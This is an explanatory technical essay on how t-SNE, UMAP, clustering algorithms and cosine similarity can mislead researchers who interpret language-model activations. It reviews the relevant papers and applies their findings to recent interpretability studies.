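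According to its published loss function, UMAP arranges points in the plane to reproduce these similarities. Each pair attracts with weight μᵢⱼ and repels with weight 1 − μᵢⱼ. Since most pairs aren't neighbours, nearly every pair should repel at almost full strength. Computing all these repulsions would be slow, so UMAP uses negative sampling. Each time it pulls two neighbours together, it pushes one of them away from m randomly chosen points (five by default).

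Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what this shortcut does. On average, the repulsion between i and j has weight (dᵢ + dⱼ)m/2n instead of 1 − μᵢⱼ, where dᵢ is now the sum of point i's similarities, usually close to log₂k. In a dataset of cells from the worm *C. elegans*, the intended weight averaged 0.9999, while the largest actual weight was 0.0043. The similarity that UMAP really aims for in the plane is therefore

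μᵢⱼ / [μᵢⱼ + (dᵢ + dⱼ)m/2n].

With 10,000 points and default settings, the second term in the denominator is about 0.002, so a neighbour with μ = 1 has a target of 0.998 and one with μ = 0.1 has a target of 0.98. UMAP therefore pulls both towards almost the same position as the point and pushes every non-neighbour away. This preserves which points are neighbours but discards nearly all information about how near they are.

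Damrich and Hamprecht tested this by reversing the similarities in the worm data, so that the farthest of each cell's 30 neighbours counted as the most similar. The map looked much the same, if anything slightly better. They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring. Although the data were already two-dimensional and UMAP started from the points' original positions, it squeezed the ring's band almost to a line. In the worm data, one cell type that clearly varied in two directions in a PCA plot became a thin curve in the UMAP map.

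*From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) reports that UMAP's published loss produces too much repulsion in practice, and Damrich and Hamprecht conjecture that UMAP makes good pictures because negative sampling balances attraction and repulsion. Even so, the width of a UMAP island or the thinness of a UMAP curve is weak evidence about the original data.

### The same map from strong and weak clusters

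Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that the strength of clusters in the data "cannot always be inferred from the t-SNE output". The proof depends on a simple fact: adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the affinities unchanged. For each pair,

exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + C)/2σᵢ²) = exp(−C/2σᵢ²) · exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²).

The factor exp(−C/2σᵢ²) is the same for every j, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator of p(j|i). The entropy at each σᵢ is therefore unchanged, so the program picks the same σᵢ and minimises the same loss.

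Points with these larger distances always exist. We can construct them by giving each point its own new coordinate axis and moving it √(C/2) along that axis. Any two points then differ on two new axes, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance. Independent noise has nearly the same effect in high dimensions, because noise with variance s² in each of d coordinates adds about 2ds² to every squared distance, with little variation between pairs.

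Suppose two large groups have a squared distance of 1 within each group and 2 between them. The distance between groups is then 41 percent larger than the distance within them. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the values to 101 and 102, which shrinks the difference in distance to half a percent. The silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group on a scale from −1 to 1, drops from 0.29 to 0.005. t-SNE gives exactly the same maps for both datasets.

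Bergam and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any dataset divided into groups and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is ε times as large and which has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. A possible map is any layout at which the gradient of the loss is zero, so the optimisation could stop there. Even a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

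They built such an "impostor" for a well-known set of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. Its t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from the map of the real cells, although the distances between its points were almost uniform. UMAP also gave both datasets similar maps, with the islands in different positions. The impostor keeps the order of all the distances, so every point has the same nearest neighbours as in the real data. Damrich and Hamprecht's work suggests that this is why the maps look alike, since UMAP relies mostly on the list of neighbours.

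Researchers usually reduce the data with PCA before running t-SNE, which breaks the exact invariance. But Bergam and colleagues found that datasets with very different cluster strengths could produce similar maps even after this step.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) gave a more extreme example in the preprint of the same paper, using 100 points in 100 dimensions. The t-SNE map showed two compact, widely separated clusters with a silhouette score of 0.918, but the same two groups scored 0.006 in the original data.

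The two clusters that t-SNE showed in this example may reflect a faint but consistent division in the data, which t-SNE magnified. The shortest distance between the two groups was 99.8 percent of the longest distance within either group. For 100 independent random points in 100 dimensions, a rough calculation puts this ratio at about 60 percent. The distances were therefore much closer to equal than they would be among random points, and data like this can still contain such a division. A low silhouette score doesn't rule it out, because many real clusters in high dimensions also score low when noise adds so much to every distance. The preprint called the impostor "arbitrarily unclustered", but the more careful conference version describes it as having "minimal cluster separation" and stresses that it keeps the order of the distances.

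A second theorem shows that any two possible t-SNE maps with the same number of points can come from datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points at equal distances from one another and changed the squared distances by at most 1 percent. Different changes produced strikingly different maps. This matters for activations because distances between random points in thousands of dimensions are also nearly equal, and t-SNE can build an entire map from the small differences that remain.

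### Missed clusters and hidden outliers

The maps can also hide structure. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters correctly. When they added a single point at the mean of the data, the map no longer showed two separate clusters. The same thing happened with 5,000 points.

In high dimensions, points in a cloud are rarely near its mean, and the squared distance from a point to the mean is only about half the squared distance between two points. A point added at the mean therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point and takes a large share of their affinity, which leaves less for members of their own cluster. The effect is stronger at lower perplexity. One such point affected UMAP less, but several could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

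Researchers could cause this problem by accident, since it's natural to add the average activation, or the average of each class, to a plot as a landmark. On a t-SNE map, these landmarks can rearrange the points around them, so it's safer to compute the map without the averages.

t-SNE and UMAP can also hide outliers that exist in the original activations. However far an activation is from the rest, its affinities still add up to 1, so t-SNE treats it as having neighbours and puts it near them. Bergam and colleagues measured an outlier by the gap between it and the other points, divided by the diameter of the other points or by 1, whichever is larger. They proved that in a large t-SNE map this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3, whatever the data. In practice it was seldom above 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, a PCA plot kept most of the fraudulent records apart,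 while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. UMAP also hid outliers, often placing them deep inside clusters. Neither kind of map is therefore reliable for finding a few abnormal activations.

One experiment used a language model's sentence embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points designed to bridge the clusters halved the map's silhouette score, but adding 1,100 distant outliers did not degrade the clusters.

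### The case for the maps

According to Bergam and colleagues, Linderman and Steinerberger (*Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, 2019) and Arora, Hu and Kothari (*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, 2018) proved that if the data contain sufficiently well-separated, roughly spherical clusters, gradient descent produces a map that shows them. The result of Arora and colleagues covers a broad family of cluster shapes. These theorems show when clusters in the data will appear in the map, but a researcher looking at a map needs to know whether its clusters exist in the data. In 2021, Yang and colleagues also found real datasets that have clear clusters but don't meet the theorems' conditions, and t-SNE failed to show those clusters even after reasonable tuning.

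t-SNE's invariance to added constants can also help. When Bergam and colleagues raised the dimension of two Gaussian clusters from 250 to 4,000, the distances became nearly uniform, but t-SNE still showed two islands because it removed the noise that hid the clusters. t-SNE uses the same operation when it exaggerates a faint division as when it recovers a real one, so readers can't tell from the map alone which has happened.

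Biologists use these maps to sort cells by gene activity, so they have argued about this question for years. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest in the map. The Jaccard distance between the two lists averaged above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. They also ranked the cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings in the maps correlated at most 0.4 with those in the original data. In another test, they placed uniformly distributed points on a UMAP map fitted to real cells, and the points took on a structure similar to that of the cells.

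To show how arbitrary the maps are, Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By two measures, the elephant preserved distances about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but argued that the two measures did not capture what the maps are meant to show. They checked how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the map belonged to the same cell type. The figure was above 90 percent for t-SNE and UMAP, and below 62 percent for the elephant and a two-dimensional PCA plot. The t-SNE and UMAP maps kept only 15 to 40 percent of the original nearest neighbours, so the new neighbours were mostly cells of the same type. The cell types came from clustering, which could have favoured the maps, but a simulated dataset with known types gave the same result.

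In their reply, Lause and colleagues refute the claim that the maps are as arbitrary as a plot made in the shape of an elephant, but they don't show that the gaps between clusters exist in the original data. They found much higher silhouette scores in the maps than in the original data, and they count this in the maps' favour because it makes the cell types easier to see. Bergam and colleagues would call the same increase exaggeration.

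Both sides of the debate accept that the maps distort distances, and neither recommends calculating anything from map coordinates. But Chari and Pachter call the maps counter-productive for exploration, while Lause and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test in the original data. The second position seems more reasonable, provided that researchers do run the test and that it is independent of the map. Chari and Pachter point out that standard software for cell data often gives the clustering and mapping algorithms the same nearest-neighbour graph. When it does, a match between the clusters and the islands on the map confirms very little.

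### Does agreement between t-SNE and UMAP prove anything?

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) relied partly on agreement of this kind in *The Shape of Addition*, a study of arithmetic in language models. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, add three ten-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems. They recorded the final-layer activation, a vector of 2,560 numbers, as the model produced the fifth digit of each answer, and mapped these activations with UMAP using cosine distance.

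The map had ten islands, one for each digit the model was about to write. Each island contained three strands, one for each possible carry from the columns to the right (0, 1 or 2). Wen and colleagues traced paths that ran between islands and joined activations with the same column sum before the carry. Wrong answers lay mostly in the sparse areas between islands. Wen and colleagues concluded that the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and makes a mistake when noise pushes that quantity past a whole number.

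t-SNE showed the same islands and strands, and Wen and colleagues called this consistency "strong evidence" that the paths are an intrinsic feature of the residual stream. They also reported trustworthiness, a score that falls when a map makes neighbours of points that were not neighbours originally. It was 0.995 for UMAP, 0.991 for t-SNE and 0.863 for PCA.

The agreement makes it unlikely that the strands come from an unlucky starting layout or from UMAP's negative sampling, which t-SNE doesn't use. But both methods begin with near neighbours and try to keep them together. Damrich and Hamprecht describe earlier work that places the two on a single spectrum, where they differ mainly in the strength of repulsion. An error in the choice of neighbours, for example from an unsuitable distance measure, would probably appear in both maps. An exaggerated gap probably would too, since both methods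 drew the impostor cells much like the real ones. The trustworthiness score can't reveal the exaggeration, because it depends only on the order of the original distances, which is the same for the impostor and the real data. A given map therefore gets the same score for both.

PCA separated the digits but did not show the strands, which Wen and colleagues took as a sign that the structure is nonlinear. A simpler explanation is that the first two components contain only 18 percent of the variance, and the carry lies mostly in the rest. Their finding that a linear probe could read the carry from the activations with 97 percent accuracy supports this explanation.

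Wen and colleagues have better evidence than the maps. For each problem, they calculated how much the right-hand columns contribute to the next column. This is a decimal number such as 1.51, and its whole part is the carry. As their theory predicts, the model made most of its off-by-one errors when this number was close to a whole number. This result doesn't use a map. They also measured cosine distances in the original 2,560 dimensions. Along most of the paths, the distance from a central group of activations rose steadily as the number increased or decreased from that group's value. This check shows that the order along the paths is not an artifact of UMAP, but it doesn't establish that gaps separate the strands.

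They also pushed activations from the average for one state towards the average for another, and the model's answer changed from 4 to 5. Activations near the boundary needed a smaller push. This is weaker support for the continuous carry than it appears, because the two states differed in the digit written as well as in the carry. The final layer feeds almost directly into the output, so a push towards the average for 5 should make the answer 5 more likely whatever the shape of the representation.

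### A map that may have torn its data

In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) searched the activations of DeepRx, a network that decodes radio signals, for groups that correspond to distinct concepts. They came to distrust UMAP in one part of the study but relied on it in another.

Tuononen and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on 40,000 activations from one layer near the output, with and without first reducing them to five dimensions with UMAP. Without UMAP, the algorithm found 139 clusters, some of which corresponded to very clear or very noisy signals. With UMAP, it found 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. They suspected that UMAP had "torn" a continuous cloud of activations into pieces.

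That suspicion is plausible. Chari and Pachter ran UMAP on a Swiss roll, a continuous sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and with some settings the sheet broke into separate islands. The clusters in the radio data also averaged only about 20 activations, close to the 15 neighbours that UMAP links by default, as they might if they were fragments of the neighbour graph. The number of clusters can't confirm this, but one could test it directly by checking whether activations on either side of a gap in the map were near neighbours in the original space.

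In an earlier layer, clustering without UMAP put nearly all the activations into one group. Tuononen and colleagues concluded that the network has no distinct concepts there and turned to a two-dimensional UMAP map. The map showed a continuous path from noisy signals to clear ones, which they interpreted as the network's main internal variable. They found this convincing partly because conventional receivers also adapt gradually to noise. So they rejected UMAP's output when it made no physical sense and accepted it when it matched what they expected.

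Part of the second finding holds despite this objection. UMAP had no access to the noise levels, so the smooth change of colour along the path shows that activations close together in the original space tend to come from similarly noisy signals. The shape of the path is less reliable, because the standard preprocessing produced one path and the improved preprocessing produced two that met at the noisy end. A thin path would also be poor evidence that noise is the only important variable, since UMAP squeezed even a flat ring almost to a line. A test without a map gives better evidence. Separate networks were trained to predict other properties of the signal from DeepRx's activations, and for the spread in the signal's arrival times they did little better than guessing the average.

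## When does a clustering algorithm report groups that are not there?

The most popular clustering algorithms will divide any data into groups, even data that have none. Anyone reading a two-dimensional map has to judge by eye where one group ends and the next begins, whereas a clustering algorithm draws the boundaries by a fixed rule. It can also work on the original activations, which avoids the map's distortions.

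### How the algorithms form groups

In k-means, the user chooses the number of groups, k. Chen and Witten (2022) describe the standard procedure in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*. It picks k data points at random as starting centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the mean of its points. It repeats the last two steps until no point changes group. The total squared distance from points to centres never rises, but the result is often only a local minimum that depends on the starting centres. No step checks whether k groups describe the data better than one. With k = 10, k-means will therefore return ten groups from a featureless cloud, so the ten groups of emotion vectors in the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are not evidence that the model has ten families of emotion.

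Hierarchical clustering starts with each point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until all n points are in one group. The distance between two groups can be measured between their nearest members (single linkage), between their farthest members (complete linkage), or as the average over all pairs across the two groups (average linkage). The merges form a tree, which the user can cut into any number of groups from 1 to n.

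Density-based methods group points that lie in crowded regions. DBSCAN calls a point a core point if at least m points lie within a radius ε of it. It joins core points that are within ε of each other, adds any other points within ε of a core point, and labels the rest as noise. HDBSCAN, its successor, covers all radii and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of them. Both methods can leave points ungrouped, but they can still report a chance clump as a group.

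A clustering method that assigns every point to a group can hide evidence that most points don't belong to one. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) represents each sentence of reasoning by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as an average activation. HDBSCAN labelled 77.1 percent of these sentences as noise. The main analysis instead uses k-means with 12 groups, partly because it gives every sentence a group. HDBSCAN's result suggests that most sentences don't belong to any dense group, which the k-means groups alone would not show.

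### Splitting one bell curve

Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The numbers all come from one group, but k-means with k = 2 splits them close to zero into a negative half and a positive half.

The average distance of a draw from zero is √(2/π), so the halves have means of about −0.80 and 0.80. The variance between the halves is 0.80², or 2/π, which means the split explains 64 percent of the total variance. Each half keeps a variance of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.60. An ordinary t-test divides the difference between the means by its standard error:

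t = 1.60 / (0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13.

The p-value is about 10⁻²³. More data make the problem worse, because t grows with the square root of the sample size. With 10,000 draws from the same distribution, t is about 132.

The t-test is invalid here because it uses the same data that k-means used to form the groups. The test assumes that the researcher fixed the groups in advance, but k-means put the low numbers in one group and the high numbers in the other, so the means had to differ.

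Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) point out in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that testing the groups on fresh data doesn't solve this. If we find the cut with one set of 100 draws and apply it to 100 new ones, the new draws also fall on either side of zero, and t is again about 13. We could instead test a different variable, such as whether a model's answers differ between two groups of activations. That test can be valid, but it only shows that the answers are related to the activations, and the relationship could be gradual, with no separate groups.

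### Two ways to correct the test

Gao and colleagues use selective inference, which compares the result only with data sets that would have led to the same test. They move the two clusters together or apart along the line between their means and find the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same clusters. The p-value is the probability, if the true means are equal, that the distance between the cluster means is at least as large as the one observed, given that it is one of those distances.

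For the bell curve, we can do this by hand. The draw nearest to zero is typically about 0.0125 away, so the halves can move towards each other by about 0.025 in total before a draw changes sides. The observed difference is 1.596, so any difference below 1.571 would have given different clusters. For two groups of 50 fixed in advance, the difference between means has a standard deviation of 0.2, so even 1.571 would be extremely unlikely. But if the difference is at least 1.571, the probability that it is at least 1.596 is 0.37, so the p-value is 0.37 instead of 10⁻²³. The test can still detect real groups. If the draws came from two bell curves centred on −3 and 3, the halves could move towards each other by about 1 before any draw changed sides, and the p-value would be below 10⁻⁵⁰.

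Chen and Witten extended the method to k-means. Both versions assume that the points are independent and normally distributed, with the same known variance in every coordinate. Activations violate these assumptions because some coordinates vary far more than others and tokens from the same text are related, so the p-values are not exact for activations.

Simulating unclustered data is more flexible. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2013) improved SigClust, a test of this kind that defines a single cluster as a multivariate normal distribution. SigClust splits the data in two with k-means and computes the share of variance left within the groups. It then simulates many normal data sets with the same estimated variances, splits each one the same way, and counts how often the share is as low as in the real data. For the bell curve,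 the simulated sets also leave about 36 percent of the variance within the groups, so the split is not evidence of two clusters.

The simulated data must resemble the real data in everything except the groups. SigClust can reject a uniform or heavy-tailed distribution, even though neither has separate groups. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) therefore proposes comparing the data with a distribution that has a single peak but need not be normal.

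Whether data appear clustered can depend on the null model they are compared with. *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (2026) tests for clusters among khipus, the knotted cords on which the Inka kept records. The real data had somewhat higher silhouette scores than simulated normal data with the same mean and covariance, which suggested weak clustering. Shuffling each feature separately preserved its skew and its many zeros but destroyed any relation between features. For the full collection, the shuffled data had an average score of 0.259, far above the real score of 0.062. The study concludes that the apparent structure came from the shapes of the individual features' distributions. The same problem could arise with network activations, which are also often skewed and mostly zero.

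### Choosing the number of groups

The total squared distance within groups falls as k, the number of groups, rises, so it can't identify the right k by itself. Choosing k at the elbow, where the fall slows markedly, can split a single group. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) call this rule "statistical folklore". For a bell curve, which is one group, the best splits into two, three and four groups explain 64, 81 and 88 percent of the variance, so a plot of these figures bends at two or three.

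The formula for a point's silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the rest of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. Researchers often choose the k with the highest average score. The score is undefined for a single group, so this procedure can never return k = 1. By direct calculation, the two halves of the bell curve have an average silhouette of about 0.55, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.5 as reasonable structure.

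Low silhouette scores do not matter if the groups are used only for convenience. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) uses k-means to sort token embeddings into coarse codes for training a language model. Its silhouette scores were between 0.003 and 0.075, and the paper uses them only to compare sets of embeddings, "not as evidence of well-separated clusters".

The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, introduced, can return a single group. It compares W(k), the dispersion within the k groups, with its value in reference data that have no clusters:

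Gap(k) = E[log W_ref(k)] − log W(k).

The usual reference is a uniform distribution over a box that covers the data. The original rule picks the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus one standard error. Splitting a uniform distribution in half divides the within-group variance by 4, while splitting the bell curve in half divides it by only 2.75. The gap therefore shrinks from k = 1 to k = 2, and the rule correctly returns one group.

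The number of clusters (k) chosen with the gap statistic can depend on a software setting. R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* lists five rules for choosing k from the same curve. In its example, the first peak gives k = 3 and the highest peak gives k = 6.

### Distance, scaling and projection

Huang and colleagues proved a formula that shows how scaling affects clusters. For a single normal cloud, the best split into two explains a share of

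(2/π) · λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

of the variance, where λ₁ is the variance along the widest direction and the other λs are the variances along the remaining principal components. For a round cloud in two dimensions, the share is 32 percent, and a cut in any direction is equally good. If we multiply one coordinate by 10, perhaps by changing its units, the share rises to 63 percent and the cut always divides that coordinate. A single coordinate with very large values can determine the groups in the same way.

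Researchers can scale every vector to length 1 to remove differences in length, but this causes a problem for vectors close to zero, whose direction is mostly noise. For this reason, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) sets aside the weakest 5 percent of its examples before sorting the rest into 512 groups.

No distance measure works best in every case. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) compared distances for hierarchical clustering on 14 tabular datasets, none of which contained network activations. The same distance performed best with all three linkages on only two of the datasets.

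The order of clustering and projection matters too. In the khipu study, the same groups had a silhouette score of 0.817 in a UMAP map and 0.062 in the original 27 dimensions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with PCA in an earlier study. That study asked 25 language models to write a metaphor involving time, plotted embeddings of the answers along two principal components, and reported "just two primary clusters", one about rivers and one about weavers.

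Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and 12 topics. The first two components contained only 25 to 41 percent of the variance. In the full space, HDBSCAN found 6 to 17 groups per topic, a method based on a graph of similarities found 4 to 23, and a mixture model found 20 to 52. All three methods found more than two groups, but their counts varied widely. A mixture model can also use several components to fit one oddly shaped group, so its high counts don't show that there are dozens of distinct ideas.

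Reading the answers gave better evidence. A language model labelled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of answers and weavers in 13.6 percent. Sculptors and pickpockets were both more common than weavers. In the original study's answers, rivers appeared in 90.2 percent and weavers in 3.3 percent. The answers are therefore even more concentrated on one idea than the original description suggested, with a long tail of rarer ones.

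### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Some of this disagreement is unavoidable. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering method can have all of the following properties:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the groups unchanged.
- Richness: every possible grouping of the points is the result for some set of distances.
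- Consistency: shrinking distances within groups and stretching distances between groups leaves the groups unchanged.

The proof starts with a set of distances for which the method puts every point in its own group, which exists by richness. All of these distances are between groups, so by consistency, increasing them doesn't change the result. Any other set of distances can be multiplied by a number large enough that every distance exceeds the corresponding one in the first set. The method must then put every point in its own group again, and by scale invariance it must do the same for the original distances. It therefore gives the same grouping for all data, which contradicts richness.

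The theorem applies to methods that must satisfy the properties on every possible data set, so it does not imply that clusters are never real or that all groupings are equally good. Users can reasonably give up one of the properties, as they do with richness when they fix k in advance. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) describes several replies to the theorem, including applying the properties to a score for the quality of a grouping instead of to the method. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) shows that a version of k-means can satisfy all three properties if the gaps between clusters are wide enough, although it notes that the gaps assumed in its proof are very large.

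### Crystals, lobes and a galaxy in sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these vectors features, and many seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for structure in the features of Gemma 2 2B at three scales: crystals at the "atom" scale, lobes at the "brain" scale, and the overall shape of the cloud of features at the "galaxy" scale.

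A crystal is a set of four points in which one relation appears twice, such as Austria to Vienna and Switzerland to Bern. If the model represents "capital of" as a fixed direction, the vectors from each country to its capital are parallel. To look for crystals, Li and colleagues computed the difference vectors between all pairs of features and clustered them with k-means, but found "mostly noise".

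This search would also produce groups from random vectors. Suppose a, b and c are random high-dimensional vectors of equal length. They are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of b − a and c − a is about ‖a‖². Each difference has a squared length of about 2‖a‖², so their cosine is about 0.5. Two differences that share an endpoint can thus be fairly similar for no semantic reason, and k-means can group them.

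Li and colleagues then turned from features to early-layer activations for pairs of words with known relations. These did not form good parallelograms either. The differences between paired activations varied mainly along a direction that reflected word length ("Switzerland", for example, is much longer than "Bern"). They called such directions distractors and removed them with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the relation labels to find directions where the groups differ most relative to the scatter within each group. The differences then formed tight clusters by relation, and the parallelograms improved greatly.

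Removing word length is reasonable, but not all the distractors were interpretable, and LDA is designed to produce tight clusters. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and with fewer vectors than that, LDA can perfectly separate even randomly labelled groups. Li and colleagues report no null model for the crystals. Two simple checks would be to shuffle the relation labels before running LDA, and to fit the projection on some word pairs and test it on others. Li and colleagues also say in the abstract that the space of features contains crystals, but their demonstration uses activations.

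The evidence for lobes is much stronger. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 features were active in the same 256-token blocks. They sorted the features into a chosen number of lobes using these records, without the features' positions. With two lobes, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. Each of five measures of co-occurrence produced a code and mathematics lobe.

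They then tested whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions. They grouped the features a second time by cosine similarity and compared the two groupings, and the result was 954 standard deviations above a null model with shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and the result was 74 standard deviations above a null model with random directions.

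Features that are active together clearly tend to point in similar directions. But these numbers measure how certain the relationship is, and it could still be weak. With 16,000 features in two equal groups, chance agreement varies so little that a score of about 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match, would be 954 standard deviations above chance. The null models also don't test whether the lobes are separate. If features changed gradually from code to prose, splitting them into two halves would pass both tests, just as the two halves of a bell curve would differ on any related variable. Comparing against a sparse autoencoder trained on an untrained network would also help, because it would show whether the pattern depends on what the model learned.

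*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that grouping features by joint activity can recover known shapes, such as the circle of weekdays, but calls the method unreliable because features that respond to several things make the signal less clear.

At the galaxy scale, the null model was a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. The real variances instead fell off as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers. This rules out a round cloud, but it was a weak test because activations are already known to vary more in some directions than in others.

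Li and colleagues measured clustering against a better baseline, a normal distribution with the same covariance as the features. They subtracted the features' estimated entropy from the entropy of this distribution. A positive difference shows that the features are not normally distributed, which could be due to clusters, heavy tails or a curved shape. They define a larger difference as more clustering, yet they interpret reduced values in the middle layers as strong clustering. The printed formula for the normal distribution's entropy also lacks a factor of one half, and if the calculation has the same error, it would affect some layers more than others. The differences need to be recomputed before anyone relies on the claim about clustering in the middle layers.

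### Null models in two studies from 2026

Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, 2026) recorded the size of activations and gradients while eight models solved mathematics problems from five sources. They ran k-means on each of the 40 combinations of model and source, using silhouette scores to choose k between 5 and 12. In all 40, the clusters had a higher silhouette score than any of 200 random groupings with the same group sizes.

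Almost any data would pass a test that compares k-means clusters with random groupings. k-means groups nearby points together, so its clusters score better than random ones even when the data has no real groups. For example, the two halves of a bell curve have a silhouette score of 0.55, while random halves score about zero. A useful test would have compared the k-means score on the real data with its score on simulated data without clusters.

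Goudarzi and colleagues have more informative evidence. Two language models judged that 77 to 82 percent of the groups shared a specific solution method, compared with 6 to 11 percent of control sets. Asking for a different method usually moved a solution to another group in seven of eight model conditions, while rewording the problem usually did not. These results suggest that solutions with similar measurements tend to use similar methods, but they don't show that the methods form separate groups. The judged examples were the five closest to each group's centre and the controls came from random places, so a continuous spread of methods would give much the same result. A fairer control would be the five solutions closest to a random point.

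In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Levinson clustered sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 9B and looked for groups whose joint activity filled a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, as it might if the model were tracking the probabilities of several hidden states. Levinson also ran the full analysis on null clusters, which were random groupings of the same sizes. Thirteen of the real clusters passed the screening, compared with three of the null clusters.

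Two of the follow-up checks would have looked convincing without the null clusters. In all 13 real clusters, the model's predictions differed more between corners of the shape than within them, but the same was true of all three null clusters. Interventions meant to push the model's text towards a chosen corner succeeded about as often for null clusters as for most real ones. The only check that separated them was whether position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, which was true of five real clusters and no null cluster. But three null clusters are too few to rule out chance. If the five successes had fallen at random among the 16 clusters, all three null clusters would have failed 29 percent of the time.

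## Why can unrelated activations have a cosine similarity close to one?

Unrelated activations can have a cosine similarity close to one when they share a large value in a single coordinate. Suppose two activations have 4,096 coordinates each. The first 4,095 values in each are independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1, and the last value is 200 in both. Positive and negative products nearly cancel over the independent coordinates, so the inner product is about 200², or 40,000. Each squared length is about 40,000 + 4,095, so the cosine is about 40,000 / 44,095, or 0.91. Without the last coordinate, it would be close to 0, as it is for most pairs of random vectors in so many dimensions.

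The shared coordinate also squeezes real differences into a narrow range. If c is the cosine over the other 4,095 coordinates, the cosine over all 4,096 is about 0.907 + 0.093c. Two closely related activations with c = 0.5 have an overall cosine of about 0.95, compared with 0.91 for unrelated ones.

If the last coordinate is instead 200 in some activations and 0 in others, two unrelated activations that both have the large value still have a cosine similarity of about 0.91, while any other unrelated pair has one of about 0. The similarity then depends mainly on whether both activations have the large value.

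### From a narrow cone to a few coordinates

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen word occurrences in GPT-2, BERT and the older model ELMo. If activations spread evenly over all directions, this average would be zero. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. Researchers call this uneven spread anisotropy, and Ethayarajh described the activations as lying in a narrow cone.

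When activations are anisotropic, two of them can have a high cosine similarity and still be less alike than average. If random pairs of words average 0.99 in a layer, two uses of the same word with a similarity of 0.95 are less alike than random words are, though 0.95 alone would suggest that context barely affects the word's activation. Ethayarajh therefore computed the random average for each layer and subtracted it from every result.

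Two years later, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked which coordinates produce the high average. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's contribution to the cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, using models with 768 coordinates. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one coordinate supplied at least 99 percent of the average cosine. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates supplied 97 percent. They called these dominant coordinates rogue dimensions. In XLNet's last layer, one rogue dimension had an average value of 180, while the other coordinates averaged about −0.08. In word2vec, the largest share from any coordinate was 3 percent.

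The image of a narrow cone is therefore misleading, because activations can point in very different directions once a few coordinates are set aside.

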